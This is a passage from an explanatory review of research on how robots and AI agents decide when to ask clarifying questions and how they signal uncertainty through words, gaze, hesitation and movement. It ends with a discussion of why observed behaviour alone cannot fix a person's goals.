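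Sixteen people tested the robot, each requesting an item 54 times from a table with two bowls, two markers and two spoons. Half the participants stood close to widely spaced items. The others stood 3.2 metres away from items only 15 centimetres apart, which made their pointing harder to interpret. Each person used three versions of the robot. One never asked questions, one always asked at least one and kept asking until it was 95% sure, and one followed the POMDP.

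When the items were close together, the POMDP robot was 11.1% more accurate than the one that never asked. When they were spread out, all three versions were right more than 97% of the time, so questions mostly wasted time, and the robot that always asked took 3.28 seconds longer than the POMDP robot. Across both layouts, the POMDP robot was 2.17 seconds (25%) faster than the one that always asked.

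It was also 2.1% more accurate. Whitney and colleagues had expected constant questions to give the best accuracy, but they found that each question added another chance of a speech recognition error, such as hearing "yes" as "hand". The accuracy difference between these two versions was not statistically significant in the crowded layout, where the errors mattered most.

The version that never asked could also cause delays. When it was unsure, it could only wait, and people didn't immediately realise it needed more information.

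### Choosing which question to ask

An agent can also choose a question by its information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the entropy of its belief:

information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

This usually favours useful questions, but it is not the same as the value of information. The table compares questions about the three cups, again assuming that choosing the wrong cup carries no penalty.

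| Question | Information gain in bits | Chance of fetching the right cup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.52 |
| "Is it the tumbler?" | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| "Is it the teacup?" | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| "Is it the mug?" | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| "Do you want the teacup, the mug or the tumbler?" | 1.4 | 1.00 |

Asking about the teacup and asking about the mug give the same chance of success if the robot has to act after one answer. Asking about the mug has the higher information gain because a "yes" is more likely, and after a "yes" the robot would need no further questions. The last question is the most useful, but its list takes longer to say and would become tedious with ten cups.

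*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) adds a measure of how easily people can answer. The system uses a VLM to list each candidate's colour, size, shape, material, text and illustration. It asks about the attribute with the highest information gain. If several attributes tie, it chooses the one people find easiest to recall.

In a survey of what people recall about objects, 1,200 participants each looked at a picture of an object, closed it, then ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text ranked first for books, drinks and snacks, and colour ranked first for cups and bins. Size ranked last for all six kinds of object. If colour and size divide a set of cups equally well, the robot should therefore ask about colour.

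The researchers then tested the system's questions on a dataset of 120 scenes from a university campus. People answered one question from each of three methods and ranked the questions by how easy they were to answer, with 1 the easiest. All three methods used Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Method | Identified the right object | Average rank for ease |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chooses one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
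| Information gain, with ties broken by recall | 88.5% | 1.36 |

When asked for a book, the unrestricted model remarked on a particular title and asked which one to bring. The new system asked, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

The study didn't test information gain without the recall ranking, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed. The researchers also chose scenes where one good question was enough, and excluded objects the VLM had failed to detect.

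The system treats every candidate as equally likely, so it would ignore the evidence from a pointing gesture. It would rate "Is it the tumbler?" and "Is it the mug?" as equally informative, even if the gesture had made the tumbler unlikely. Terashima and colleagues suggest combining their method with one such as KnowNo, which determines when to ask but not how to make the question easy to answer.

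### Training a robot to ask

The methods described so far start with a list of candidates. But a robot in a house may have to search several rooms before it knows there is more than one cup. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM to combine searching, asking and fetching in a simulated home, a task called Ask-to-Act.

At each step, the model chooses one of 116 skills, such as going to the kitchen counter or picking up a bowl, or asks a question. It can ask about an object's attributes, location or size, and a simulated user answers yes or no. The model learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting itself to earn more reward. The reward at each step is:

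reward = task completed + subgoal reached + useful question − question over budget − time penalty

A separate language model, given the whole scene and the object the user wants, identifies in advance which subgoals and questions would help. For example, if there are four cups on one table and the user has said they don't want the red one, asking about another colour is useful, but asking whether the cup is on the table is not.

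The next table shows success rates in unfamiliar scenes and on unfamiliar tasks, which required more questions than the training tasks. The last column gives the number of questions asked in the unfamiliar scenes divided by the minimum needed.

| Method | Unfamiliar scenes | Unfamiliar tasks | Questions relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
| Training on example solutions | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
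| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o with text about what it has seen, plus examples | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o with text about the whole home, plus examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 |

The last row suggests that choosing questions is not the main difficulty. Given a complete description and a few examples, GPT-4o nearly always succeeded. It did much worse when it had to explore, and worse still when it had to rely on images. Newer models may handle the images better.

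The rewards for useful questions were important. The robot never succeeded when it was rewarded only for completing the task. When it was also rewarded for subgoals, but not for useful questions, it succeeded 34.9% of the time in unfamiliar scenes and 16.5% of the time on unfamiliar tasks.

The trained robot still asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions, so a request that needs two would lead to about five. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained versions that could ask up to one, two or four questions beyond the minimum without a penalty. Success increased with the allowance, but so did the number of questions.

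Unlike MIGU, these models don't explicitly calculate the value of asking a question. A designer can change MIGU's penalty for asking by editing one number, while Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a separate model for each question budget. Their simulated users also answered as often as needed without becoming impatient.

### When nobody can list the goals

Asking a person which of three cups they mean won't help if they want the jug, unless they can reply "none of them" and the agent can add the jug to its list of possible objects.

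*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Open-Universe Assistance Games. In these games, the person has a changing set of goals, which the agent records as text. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies. In the assistance game that CLIPS solves, by contrast, the person has one fixed goal from a known set.

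Exact inference is intractable because the possible goals are unlimited. The researchers' system, GOOD, approximates it with a language model in four steps:

1. It proposes new sets of goals after each exchange, including plausible goals the user hasn't mentioned.
2. It removes sets that are no longer likely or relevant.
3. It compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely, given the conversation.
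4. It chooses an action or continues the conversation, using a list of likely goals and a separate list of doubtful ones that it may want to ask about.

In the third step, the winner of each comparison gets two wins and the loser gets two losses. If both sets seem likely, each gets one win, and if both seem unlikely, each gets one loss. GOOD represents its uncertainty about a set's true win rate with a Beta distribution, whose mean is wins / (wins + losses). A set with 4 wins and 1 loss has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.027. With 8 wins and 2 losses, the mean is the same but the variance falls to 0.015. GOOD counts a set as likely only if its mean is high enough and its variance low enough.

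Several compatible sets of goals can all have high win rates, so the rates don't add up to 1. A win rate of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance that the user has those goals, and the rates can't go directly into the formula for the value of asking. GOOD leaves the choice between acting and asking to the language model.

The main limitation of pairwise comparison is that the right goal must be among the candidates, and thinking of that goal is much harder than ranking it. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison found the right answer every time it was among 20 candidates, while asking a model directly for the best candidate or for probabilities worked 56% to 63% of the time. When the system had to produce its own candidates, pairwise comparison was right only 33.3% of the time, about the same as the other methods.

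Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In each area, at least one version matched or outperformed agents that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. But this comparison favours GOOD because it picks the best version after the test. The tests also relied on language models to play the users and score most of the results. GOOD currently works only with text, so it would need another component to use a camera or recognise pointing.

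### Looking again instead of asking

An agent can calculate the value of another look in the same way as the value of a question. It averages over what it might see and subtracts the cost of moving:

value of looking = −(cost of the view) + Σ P(observation) × (value of acting after that observation)

If the person hasn't said which of three visible cups they want, the robot would probably see the same things whichever cup they had in mind. Looking again would then have almost no value, however little time or effort it took.

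Liu and Yang's robot arm leaves this decision to its VLM instead of calculating it. In four of the five scenes with a missing detail, the arm needed only one to three new views. The fixed-camera robots that asked for help needed one question in each scene, so in the scene where the arm needed 16 views, looking was the better choice only if asking one question was a greater burden than taking those views.

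The robot can estimate the chance that the next view will help, even though it doesn't know how many views it will need. Suppose each view carries a penalty of 0.02 and a question carries a penalty of 0.1. If each view has a 1 in 2 chance of resolving the ambiguity, the robot will need two views on average, for an expected penalty of 0.04, so it should look. If the chance is 1 in 16, the expected penalty is 0.32, so it should ask.

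Reading the packages also made people's answers easier to use. In one scene, a fixed-camera robot asked about an object's appearance, and the person replied with the name of the medicine they wanted. That robot didn't use the name and repeated its question, whereas the robot that had read the packages could match the name to one of them.

The robot with the moving camera still asked at least one question that had little value because the answer was predictable. After noticing that the requested medicine was not in view, it asked which of two other medicines the person needed. The person repeated the original request, and the robot went back to searching.

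### Smart glasses that ask for a better view

Smart glasses can't move their own camera, so the assistant has to ask the wearer to move it. *Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can ask for missing information or a better view. The system has separate components for language, vision and pointing.

The language component lists the information it has and what is missing, and gives each missing item a priority. If the wearer looks at an object and asks "Is this a good gift?", it might ask who the gift is for, then about the occasion and the budget. It asks about the most important item first and stops when nothing important is missing. It has no explicit penalty for each question, so it could keep asking after the answers had stopped being worth the wearer's time.

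The vision component identifies what the wearer is asking about, such as a menu, and finds it in the image. It checks whether the object is too large, too small or cut off at the edge, and measures blur from poor focus and movement. If necessary, it gives an instruction such as "Move further away" or "Hold steady", then checks the new image.

The pointing component estimates the depth of the scene and extends a 3D line from the base of the finger through the tip until it meets a surface. It then crops the image around the hand and the target before giving it to a VLM, which removes most of the distracting background.

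Yang and colleagues tested the vision and pointing components on 1,000 examples captured with smart glasses, half with poor images and half with pointing gestures. The next table compares models with and without the system. The first row comes from a separate set of written requests.

| Test | Model | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a request is vague | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.4% | 53.0% |
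| Giving the exact correction for a poor image | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2% | 64.6% |
| Answering a question about what someone is pointing at | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 72.6% |

Across eight VLMs, the system improved the exact corrections by 12 to 21 percentage points and the answers about pointing by 3 to 7 points. With vague requests, it was most helpful to small language models, the kind that might run on glasses. But the model in the table still misjudged almost half of the requests. An assistant that misjudges requests this way will ask about clear ones or guess at vague ones.

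The image test compared the system's instructions with reference instructions for each picture. It didn't measure whether wearers could follow the system's instructions, or how many times they would move their heads before giving up.

### The cost of interrupting people

Designers have to decide how heavily to penalize a question, and this can determine whether a robot asks. Whitney and colleagues first based each action's penalty on the number of seconds it took, then adjusted the penalties using simulations and a small pilot study. Eric Rosen, one of the researchers, explained in Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) that a question from a robot that is already certain "just takes up time". But time is an incomplete measure, because a two-second question is probably more annoying to someone on a phone call than to someone waiting for the robot.

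People seem to welcome questions when a request leaves out many details. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that receives a photograph and a request such as "tidy the desk up". The system asks where things should go, then produces an image of the result for the user to check. Six people used this system and two alternatives, then rated each from 1 to 5.

| System | Matched what I wanted | Satisfied with the interaction |
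|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no questions | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| CLARA's questions, Gemini's images | 2.97 | 3.17 |
| CLARA's questions and images | 2.90 | 3.37 |

The first two rows use the same image generator, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from the questions. But the sample is tiny, and the models date from early 2025. The study also compared asking with never asking, on tasks where a guess was likely to be wrong, so it doesn't show that people would tolerate five questions about something as simple as a cup.

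Questions may also affect how capable people think a robot is. Six of the 16 participants in the study by Whitney and colleagues believed that their robot understood phrases such as "to the left of". The robot did not understand them, but its questions often led it to the right item anyway. Such questions could make an interaction more pleasant but mislead people about which instructions the robot can follow.

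#### How people balance doubt, delay and error

Waiting for more evidence also has a drawback, because it delays the agent's response. In conversation, people typically start speaking within a quarter of a second of the end of the other person's turn, while a speech recogniser may take 1.6 seconds to produce its final result. A robot can respond sooner by acting on the recogniser's early results, but these may change as the person continues to speak.

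*Confidence in uncertainty* (Loth, Jettka and colleagues, 2018) studied how people handle this trade-off by having them control a bartending robot. Participants saw only the robot's sensor data and couldn't see or hear the customers themselves. The data included guesses about what a customer was saying and the recogniser's confidence in each guess. Participants could make the robot speak, look at a customer or serve a drink. Serving the wrong drink was a serious mistake because the robot couldn't take it back, while listing the menu unasked did little harm.

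The researchers analysed 192 trials with 16 participants, who saw early guesses in half the trials and only final results, shown as certain, in the other half. When early guesses were available, participants responded to questions about the menu after an average of 1.8 guesses, when the recogniser's confidence averaged 61%. For drink orders, they waited until its confidence averaged 73% to 74%, after 3.4 guesses for an individual order and 5.4 for a group order. This fits the rule that an agent needs less certainty when a mistake does little harm. Because the percentages are averages of this recogniser's scores, a designer can't use them directly as thresholds for another robot.

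Participants also made more mistakes when they saw the early guesses, serving 73% of drinks correctly, compared with 93% when they saw only final results. Loth and colleagues counted a drink as correct if it matched the recogniser's output, so recognition errors alone don't explain the difference.

When participants had little evidence and little time, they often asked an echo question, repeating what they thought the customer had said so the customer could confirm or correct it. This let them respond promptly without committing to a drink they couldn't take back.

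## How can an agent show its uncertainty in words, gaze and gesture?

An agent that asks a question has to choose how to word it, and an agent that acts can show the person that it might be wrong. One way to show uncertainty is to ask an echo question, as people did when they controlled the bartending robot. An agent can also hedge, look puzzled, move slowly, or reach for an object and wait for a reaction. These signals help only if people notice them and interpret them correctly.

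### Five ways to put doubt into words

Dialogue acts that express doubt differ in how much work they leave to the person. The table lists five, from least to most demanding, with made-up examples for the three cups.

| Dialogue act | Example | What the person has to do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "I think this is your mug." | Nothing, unless they want to correct it | A mistake does little harm, or the person can't settle the doubt |
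| Implicit confirmation | "I'll bring the mug over." | Speak up if it is wrong | The agent is fairly sure and can still stop |
| Explicit confirmation | "Do you want the mug?" | Answer yes or no | One candidate leads, but a mistake would be serious |
| Choice between options | "The mug or the teacup?" | Compare the options and name one | Two or three candidates are close |
| Open question | "Which cup would you like?" | Describe what they want | The agent has no short list, or the right answer may be missing from it |

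Pejsa and colleagues cite a psycholinguistic principle that conversation partners use only as much effort as they need to understand each other. By this principle, an agent should use the least demanding act that is good enough for the task.

The first two acts rely on the person to object, so they are safest when the person is paying attention and the agent can still stop or undo its action.

The choice of question also depends on the agent's belief. In the earlier example, speech and pointing gave the mug a probability of 0.52, the teacup 0.34 and the tumbler 0.14. The answer to "Do you want the mug?" would be no almost half the time, whereas "The mug or the teacup?" would include the right cup 86% of the time. An open question also covers the tumbler, or a jug the agent hasn't considered, but the person has to think of a description and the agent has to understand it.

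### Directing doubt to the person who can help

Pejsa and colleagues built an office assistant that combines words with facial expression, posture and gaze. It appears as an animated head on a screen outside its owner's office, where it relays messages and sets up meetings. It can be uncertain at five levels: whether a face is really there, whether that person wants to talk, whose turn it is to speak, what someone said, and what they want.

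For each belief, the program stores the entropy and the other doubts that may have caused it. Suppose the assistant asks two visitors whether one of them is John, and someone says "Yes". If both visitors are equally likely to have spoken, the entropy about who spoke is 1 bit. The entropy about whether the visitor on the left is John is then also 1 bit, and the program records the doubt about the speaker as its source. Hand-written rules specify which doubts can cause which others.

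Before the assistant takes a turn, a speaking policy uses this record to determine what to say, whom to address and who could resolve the doubt. If the doubt comes from poor speech recognition, the assistant asks for confirmation or clarification. If it couldn't tell who spoke, it says so and asks who it was.

While other people are talking, the assistant uses a listening policy to show doubt without words. If it has several doubts at once, it prioritizes those about people already in the conversation, then those at the lowest level, because a conversation can't work if nobody is taking part. It reacts to each doubt only once per listening period. Without these limits, the assistant would look confused much of the time, since it is unsure far more often than a person.

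A professional artist designed six expressions, each combining a face and a posture: straining to hear, straining to see, straining to perceive, bewildered, confused and understood. The program can vary each expression's intensity from zero to one. For example, if someone in the conversation may be losing interest, the assistant shows the bewildered expression at 0.15, then raises it to 0.3 after two seconds.

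The assistant uses its gaze to show who can help. It looks at the speaker if it didn't catch what they said, and looks away if nobody present can resolve the doubt.

Pejsa and colleagues illustrate the system with a scene in which two people arrive for a meeting with the owner, Zack. Zack is out, and his calendar lists only one visitor.

1. The visitors look into the office without turning to the assistant. It can't tell whether they want to talk, so it shows the bewildered expression. When they face it, it starts the conversation.
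2. It asks whether one of them is John, and the visitor on the left says "Yes". They are standing too close together for the microphones to separate them. The assistant says so and asks, "Which one of you said they're John?", looking from one to the other. They move apart, and the one on the left says, "I did." The assistant nods, smiles and says, "Right!"
3. It tries to find out whether the other visitor is joining the meeting, but the two step back and talk quietly to each other. The assistant is now unsure whether anyone is answering and whether they still want to talk to it. The second doubt takes priority because it is at a lower level. The assistant says "So…", and when the visitors turn back, it repeats its question in another form.
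4. It says, "I think Zack is running a little late." It looks confused and turns its gaze upwards, because the visitors don't know where Zack is either.

Pejsa and colleagues constructed this scene to show what the system can do. They present a trace of one interaction and no controlled trial, so their work doesn't show that visitors generally understand the expressions. They also found that small changes in an expression's appearance can greatly change how people interpret it.

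### Hesitating when someone may be leaving

An agent can also be unsure whether a conversation is over. The Directions Robot, a small humanoid that Microsoft researchers placed near the lifts in their building, tells people how to find offices and meeting rooms. It can say goodbye too early, when someone has only turned to see where it is pointing, or wait too long and ask another question as the person walks away. Bohus and Horvitz (2014), in *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations*, tried to avoid both mistakes by forecasting when people would leave and making the robot hesitate when the forecast was unclear.

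#### How the robot learned to forecast

The robot started with a hand-written rule that combines three scores between zero and one. These measure how close the person is (p), how still they are (s) and how steadily they attend to the robot (a):

P(leaving) = 1 − p × (1 − (1 − s) × (1 − a))

The rule treats people as staying if they are close and either still or attentive. Suppose someone is close (p = 0.9) and still (s = 0.8) but looking down the corridor (a = 0.2). The rule gives a probability of 0.24 that they are leaving. If they start walking and s falls to 0.2, the probability rises to 0.68. Once they are farther away and p has also fallen to 0.2, it reaches 0.93.

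Bohus and Horvitz made this rule cautious, so that it would rarely report a departure by mistake but would often report one late. They could then use it to label training data without human help. They ran the robot for five days and collected about 126,000 frames. Each frame's label showed whether the rule reported a departure, with a probability above 0.8, within the next five seconds.

They then trained a logistic regression model to predict these labels. The model converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The measurements included the position and size of the person's face, their attention, the stage of the conversation and the rule's output. The model was wrong on 10.9% of frames, compared with 24.9% for always choosing the more common label. It forecasts when the rule will signal a departure, which isn't always when the person leaves.

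#### Three thresholds and a "So…"

The robot compares the forecast with three thresholds:

- **Below the lowest threshold**, it continues the conversation.
- **Between the lowest and the middle**, it says "So…" or "Let's see…" and extends an arm towards the person.
- **Between the middle and the highest**, it pauses silently.
- **Above the highest**, it ends the conversation.

The agent checks the highest threshold continuously and the others only when it is about to speak. Saying "So…" gives it time to collect more evidence, because it can follow the word with an offer of more help if the person stays or a goodbye if they leave.

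If the doubt continues, the robot hesitates aloud up to twice, pauses silently and then continues the conversation. If the doubt clears more than two seconds after a hesitation and the person seems to be staying, it says "Sorry!" before continuing. Bohus and Horvitz set the highest of the three thresholds to avoid false alarms, but chose the other two fairly arbitrarily after watching a few interactions.

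#### What happened by the lifts

Over 19 days, the robot ran one of four versions of the system, chosen at random, in each conversation. A professional annotator then judged how 509 conversations ended. An ending was disruptive if the robot tried to continue while the last person was leaving, or hesitated in a way that disturbed their departure. It was early if the robot stopped before the person was ready.

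| Version | Conversations | Costly endings | Acceptable endings | Early endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 133 | 47.4% | 40.6% | 12.0% |
| Rule with hesitations | 123 | 40.7% | 47.2% | 12.2% |
| Forecast only | 125 | 41.6% | 41.6% | 16.8% |
| Forecast with hesitations | 128 | 22.7% | 60.2% | 17.2% |

Forecasts and hesitations each made a modest difference alone, but together they halved the share of conversations that ended badly, perhaps because hesitating helps only if the robot becomes unsure early enough. The robot hesitated 130 times with the forecast and only 38 times with the rule. The forecast versions also ended more conversations early because of mistaken forecasts, but that increase could be due to chance.

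The annotator judged 86% of the hesitations acceptable with the forecast and 63% with the rule. Other hesitations kept people waiting for an answer, seemed to interrupt them, or made someone who was leaving turn around and sometimes stop. Bohus and Horvitz suggest that "um" or "uh" might work better in these cases, because a long "So…" can sound like an invitation to speak.

One annotator made the judgements from recordings, and the study didn't ask visitors what they thought "So…" meant. The study shows that hesitating improved the robot's timing, but this could happen even if nobody recognised the hesitation as a sign of doubt.

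### Doubt in the way a robot moves

A robot without a face or a voice can still show doubt through its movements. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, tested this with a robot arm that follows spoken instructions to move puzzle pieces but never speaks. After each word, it updates its probabilities for which piece the person means. The strength of its evidence is the gap between the two highest probabilities. The weaker the evidence, the more slowly the arm moves and the longer it waits over a piece before picking it up:

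waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − strength of evidence)

If the arm were choosing between cups and the probabilities were 0.52 for the mug and 0.34 for the teacup, the gap would be 0.18 and the arm would wait about 2.5 seconds. With probabilities of 0.88 and 0.08, it would wait 0.6 seconds.

The wait gives the person time to object. The program treats "no" as a correction of the current movement only after half the movement's expected duration, when the arm's target should be clear. After such a correction, it rules out that piece and considers the others.

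Hough and Schlangen compared this arm with a version that always moved at the same maximum speed and waited 1.5 seconds. Eleven people watched videos of both versions and rated how confident the arm seemed after it placed each piece. Their ratings correlated with the program's internal confidence at 0.73 when the arm varied its movement and at 0.40 when it didn't. Observers could therefore see how uncertain the program was, as well as whether it was uncertain.

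Participants could judge how well the arm had understood the instructions from either version, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.84. Both versions visibly switched to another piece after a correction, which is probably what people noticed. The sample was small and the participants only watched, so the study doesn't show whether someone giving instructions would notice the slower movement or use it to help.

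#### Reaching for an object to check

The speed of a robot's arm can show how unsure the robot is, and the arm's direction can show which object it has chosen. *Multimodal Continuation-style Architectures for Human-Robot Interaction* (Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky, 2019) describes an animated agent that reaches for an object to check its understanding. When the person says "The plate", the agent reaches for a plate and says, "Okay, go on." The person can then point and say "Put it there", or correct the agent before it moves anything. The reach serves as an implicit confirmation even when the agent would struggle to describe the plate in words.

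The agent asks questions when a pointing gesture is ambiguous. In one example, "there" could mean either of two objects or an empty spot. The agent stores these options in a stack, a list in which it can use only the top item. It asks about that option, removes it if the user says no, and moves on to the next. It also stores the unfinished instruction, so it can put the object in the right place once the user says yes.

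Each question is easy to answer, but the sequence can be long. An agent that used this method for the three cups until it heard a yes would need 1.6 questions on average if it started with the most likely cup, and 2.4 if it started with the least likely. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky describe example exchanges but no test with users.

### What do people see in a hesitant movement?

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, tested whether people can tell different kinds of doubt apart. They divided the movement of a robot's hand into movement towards or away from the target, which shows how committed the robot is, and movement around the target, which shows how much it is checking. They added pauses and small twitches, then combined these elements into four motions.

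| Motion | What it represents | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Complete and consistent information | Direct approach with one pause |
| Curious | Incomplete information | Approach with two pauses and sideways shifts of 20 degrees |
| Hesitant | Conflicting information | Slow approach, five pauses and three slow retreats of 5 centimetres |
| Fearful | Possible danger | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver |

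Participants watched animations of a robot arm and described each one in their own words. They then chose from the four states, "none" and "other". For every motion, participants chose the intended state most often, and significantly more often than chance. Changing a single feature could also make a state seem more or less intense.

The task was easier than it would be in a kitchen because all four animations played together in a loop. Participants could compare them, whereas someone working with a robot sees one movement at a time. Participants also judged what state the robot seemed to be in, but the study didn't test whether they knew what it needed. This matters because a robot with incomplete information may only need a moment to look around, while one with conflicting instructions may need an answer.

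People can also misread the reason for a pause. According to *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), people use hesitation to show uncertainty, negotiate who goes first and soften a commitment. A robot that stops near a cup might therefore seem to be letting the person take it. Bector and colleagues cite findings that the timing of a robot's movement also affects what observers assume about the object it is handling. If a robot carries a cup slowly because it isn't sure it has the right one, someone might conclude that the cup is full.

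A few words could remove this ambiguity, but they should match the robot's movement. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that nonverbal signs of uncertainty outweigh verbal ones between people. If the same is true of robots, "I think this is your mug" may convey little doubt when the arm delivers the mug quickly and smoothly. Leusmann and colleagues consider it an open question which robot signals people understand.

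### Do a model's hedges match its accuracy?

A hedge is useful only if it gives the listener roughly as much confidence as the agent's past accuracy justifies. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) examines how people interpret hedges and how well language models use them.

The first part of the study used 560 hedged answers in seven languages, all written by GPT-5 mini. Ten people per language rated how confident the AI seemed in each answer, giving a range instead of a single number. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide, and some people's ranges for the same answer didn't overlap. So no exact percentage can represent what "probably" means to everyone.

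Interpretations also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than speakers of the other languages, while Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones. An assistant that translates its hedges word for word may therefore convey different degrees of doubt in different languages.

The second part tested 23 open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual questions in each language. On multiple-choice questions, the models' token probabilities were the best calibrated measure of confidence, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. Some verbal expressions corresponded to less than 25% confidence, although random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

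An assistant in conversation usually has no list of options to choose from. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options in a smaller test, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, but both did badly, with calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively, where zero is perfect. Part of the error for hedges comes from their vagueness, because the measure spreads each hedge over the range of confidence that people might read into it.

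*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) evaluates hedges by how often the answers that contain them are right. If a model is right in 70 of 100 answers containing "probably", the word has a confidence of 0.70. In the study, models' hedges were an unreliable guide to their accuracy.

Larger models were better calibrated in the tests by Terranova and colleagues, so the strongest current models may do better. But the test questions had factual answers, and a model that hedges well about facts may not hedge well when guessing which cup someone wants. Participants also read the hedges as text, whereas a voice assistant's tone could make it sound more or less certain.

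Developers could calculate a calibrated probability and select a phrase that people interpret as being close to it, instead of letting the language model choose its own hedge. Terranova and colleagues built a program that could help by estimating how much confidence people would, on average, read into a new phrase. It compares the phrase with others that people have already rated, and its estimates were off by 0.075 on average. Even a well-chosen hedge doesn't name the main alternative, as a question like "The mug or the teacup?" does.

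### Does hesitating make an agent seem incompetent?

Some evidence suggests that an agent can show uncertainty by moving hesitantly. Bector and colleagues cite recent work in which observers associated a robot arm's hesitant movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success. A designer who wants people to trust a robot might therefore make all its movements smooth and fast.

A lower opinion of a robot that hesitates may be accurate. Suppose a robot is asked for a cup 100 times and brings the right one 80 times. It hesitates 30 times, including 15 of the 20 times it is wrong. It is then right 50% of the time when it hesitates and 93% of the time when it doesn't, so the person knows when to check. If it hesitated at random, it would be right about 80% of the time in both cases, and hesitating would make it seem less competent without showing the person which cups to check.

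Bector and colleagues also cite a study in which a robot gave nonverbal warnings before it performed poorly. The warnings improved the interaction and gave people more suitable expectations. A robot that moves the same way regardless of its uncertainty may seem more certain and capable than it is.

Without spoken hesitations, a system often leaves a long silence while it works out what to say. Bohus and Horvitz cite an experiment in which a system, with a person secretly doing part of its work, used filled pauses and corrected itself as it spoke. It responded sooner than a system that prepared its whole reply first, and people found it more efficient even though its replies were longer. However, listeners may hear the awkward pauses and stretched words of synthetic hesitations as faults in the voice.

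More realistic hesitations could solve that problem, but Leusmann and colleagues warn that people may find a robot uncanny if it imitates human signs of doubt too closely. They suggest that robots could also use artificial signals, such as lights. A light would not imitate a person, but people would first have to learn what it meant.

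## What can such evidence not establish about a person's goals?

Better equipment would prevent many of an agent's mistakes. A better speech recogniser could stop a robot from hearing "mug" as "jug", and another camera view could show it what is behind a teapot. Other mistakes would remain even if the agent had a perfect record of everything the person said and did. The record might fit several goals, the right goal might not be among those the agent considers, or the person might not have decided what they want.

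### One behaviour, several goals

Suppose someone has a snack with their tea every evening, choosing a biscuit 73% of the time and fruit the rest of the time. A household assistant has to decide whether to keep buying biscuits. With only two options, the Boltzmann rule takes a simpler form, and this version adds a term for temptation:

P(biscuit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d + t)))

Here d is how much more the person, on reflection, wants the biscuit than the fruit, t is the temptation that pushes them towards the biscuit but isn't part of what they want, and β is the rationality parameter.

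| Explanation | d | t | β | P(biscuit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers biscuits and chooses carefully | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Strongly prefers biscuits but chooses carelessly | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Prefers fruit but gives in to temptation | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Prefers fruit but tends to pick what they want less | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.73 |

Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that different explanations predict exactly the same data. Watching for more evenings would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, but it wouldn't help show which row is correct, and the assistant's decision depends on that. Someone who prefers biscuits will be glad of a full tin, while someone who prefers fruit may want the assistant to stop buying biscuits.

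Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose an observer knows how the person would act in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn from watching.
2. An explanation of this behaviour has two parts. A reward function says how much the person wants each outcome, and a "planner" turns those wants into actions, including all the person's mistakes and biases.
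3. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour. Observation alone therefore rules out no reward function.
4. The observer might try to choose the simplest explanation, the one that the shortest computer program can generate.
5. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they need only a description of the behaviour and a few short instructions.

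One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. Another is that they want exactly what they do at every moment, so they never make a mistake. Choosing the simplest explanation also can't separate a sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it, as in the last row of the table.

A sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers change how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove step 3, but they offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture supported by argument.

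The proof allows for planners that no real person has, so it doesn't mean that inferring goals is hopeless. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", and an agent can't learn them from behaviour alone. If an agent infers that someone wants fruit, the reliability of that inference depends on the assumptions its designers built in.

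### What assumptions and richer evidence can add

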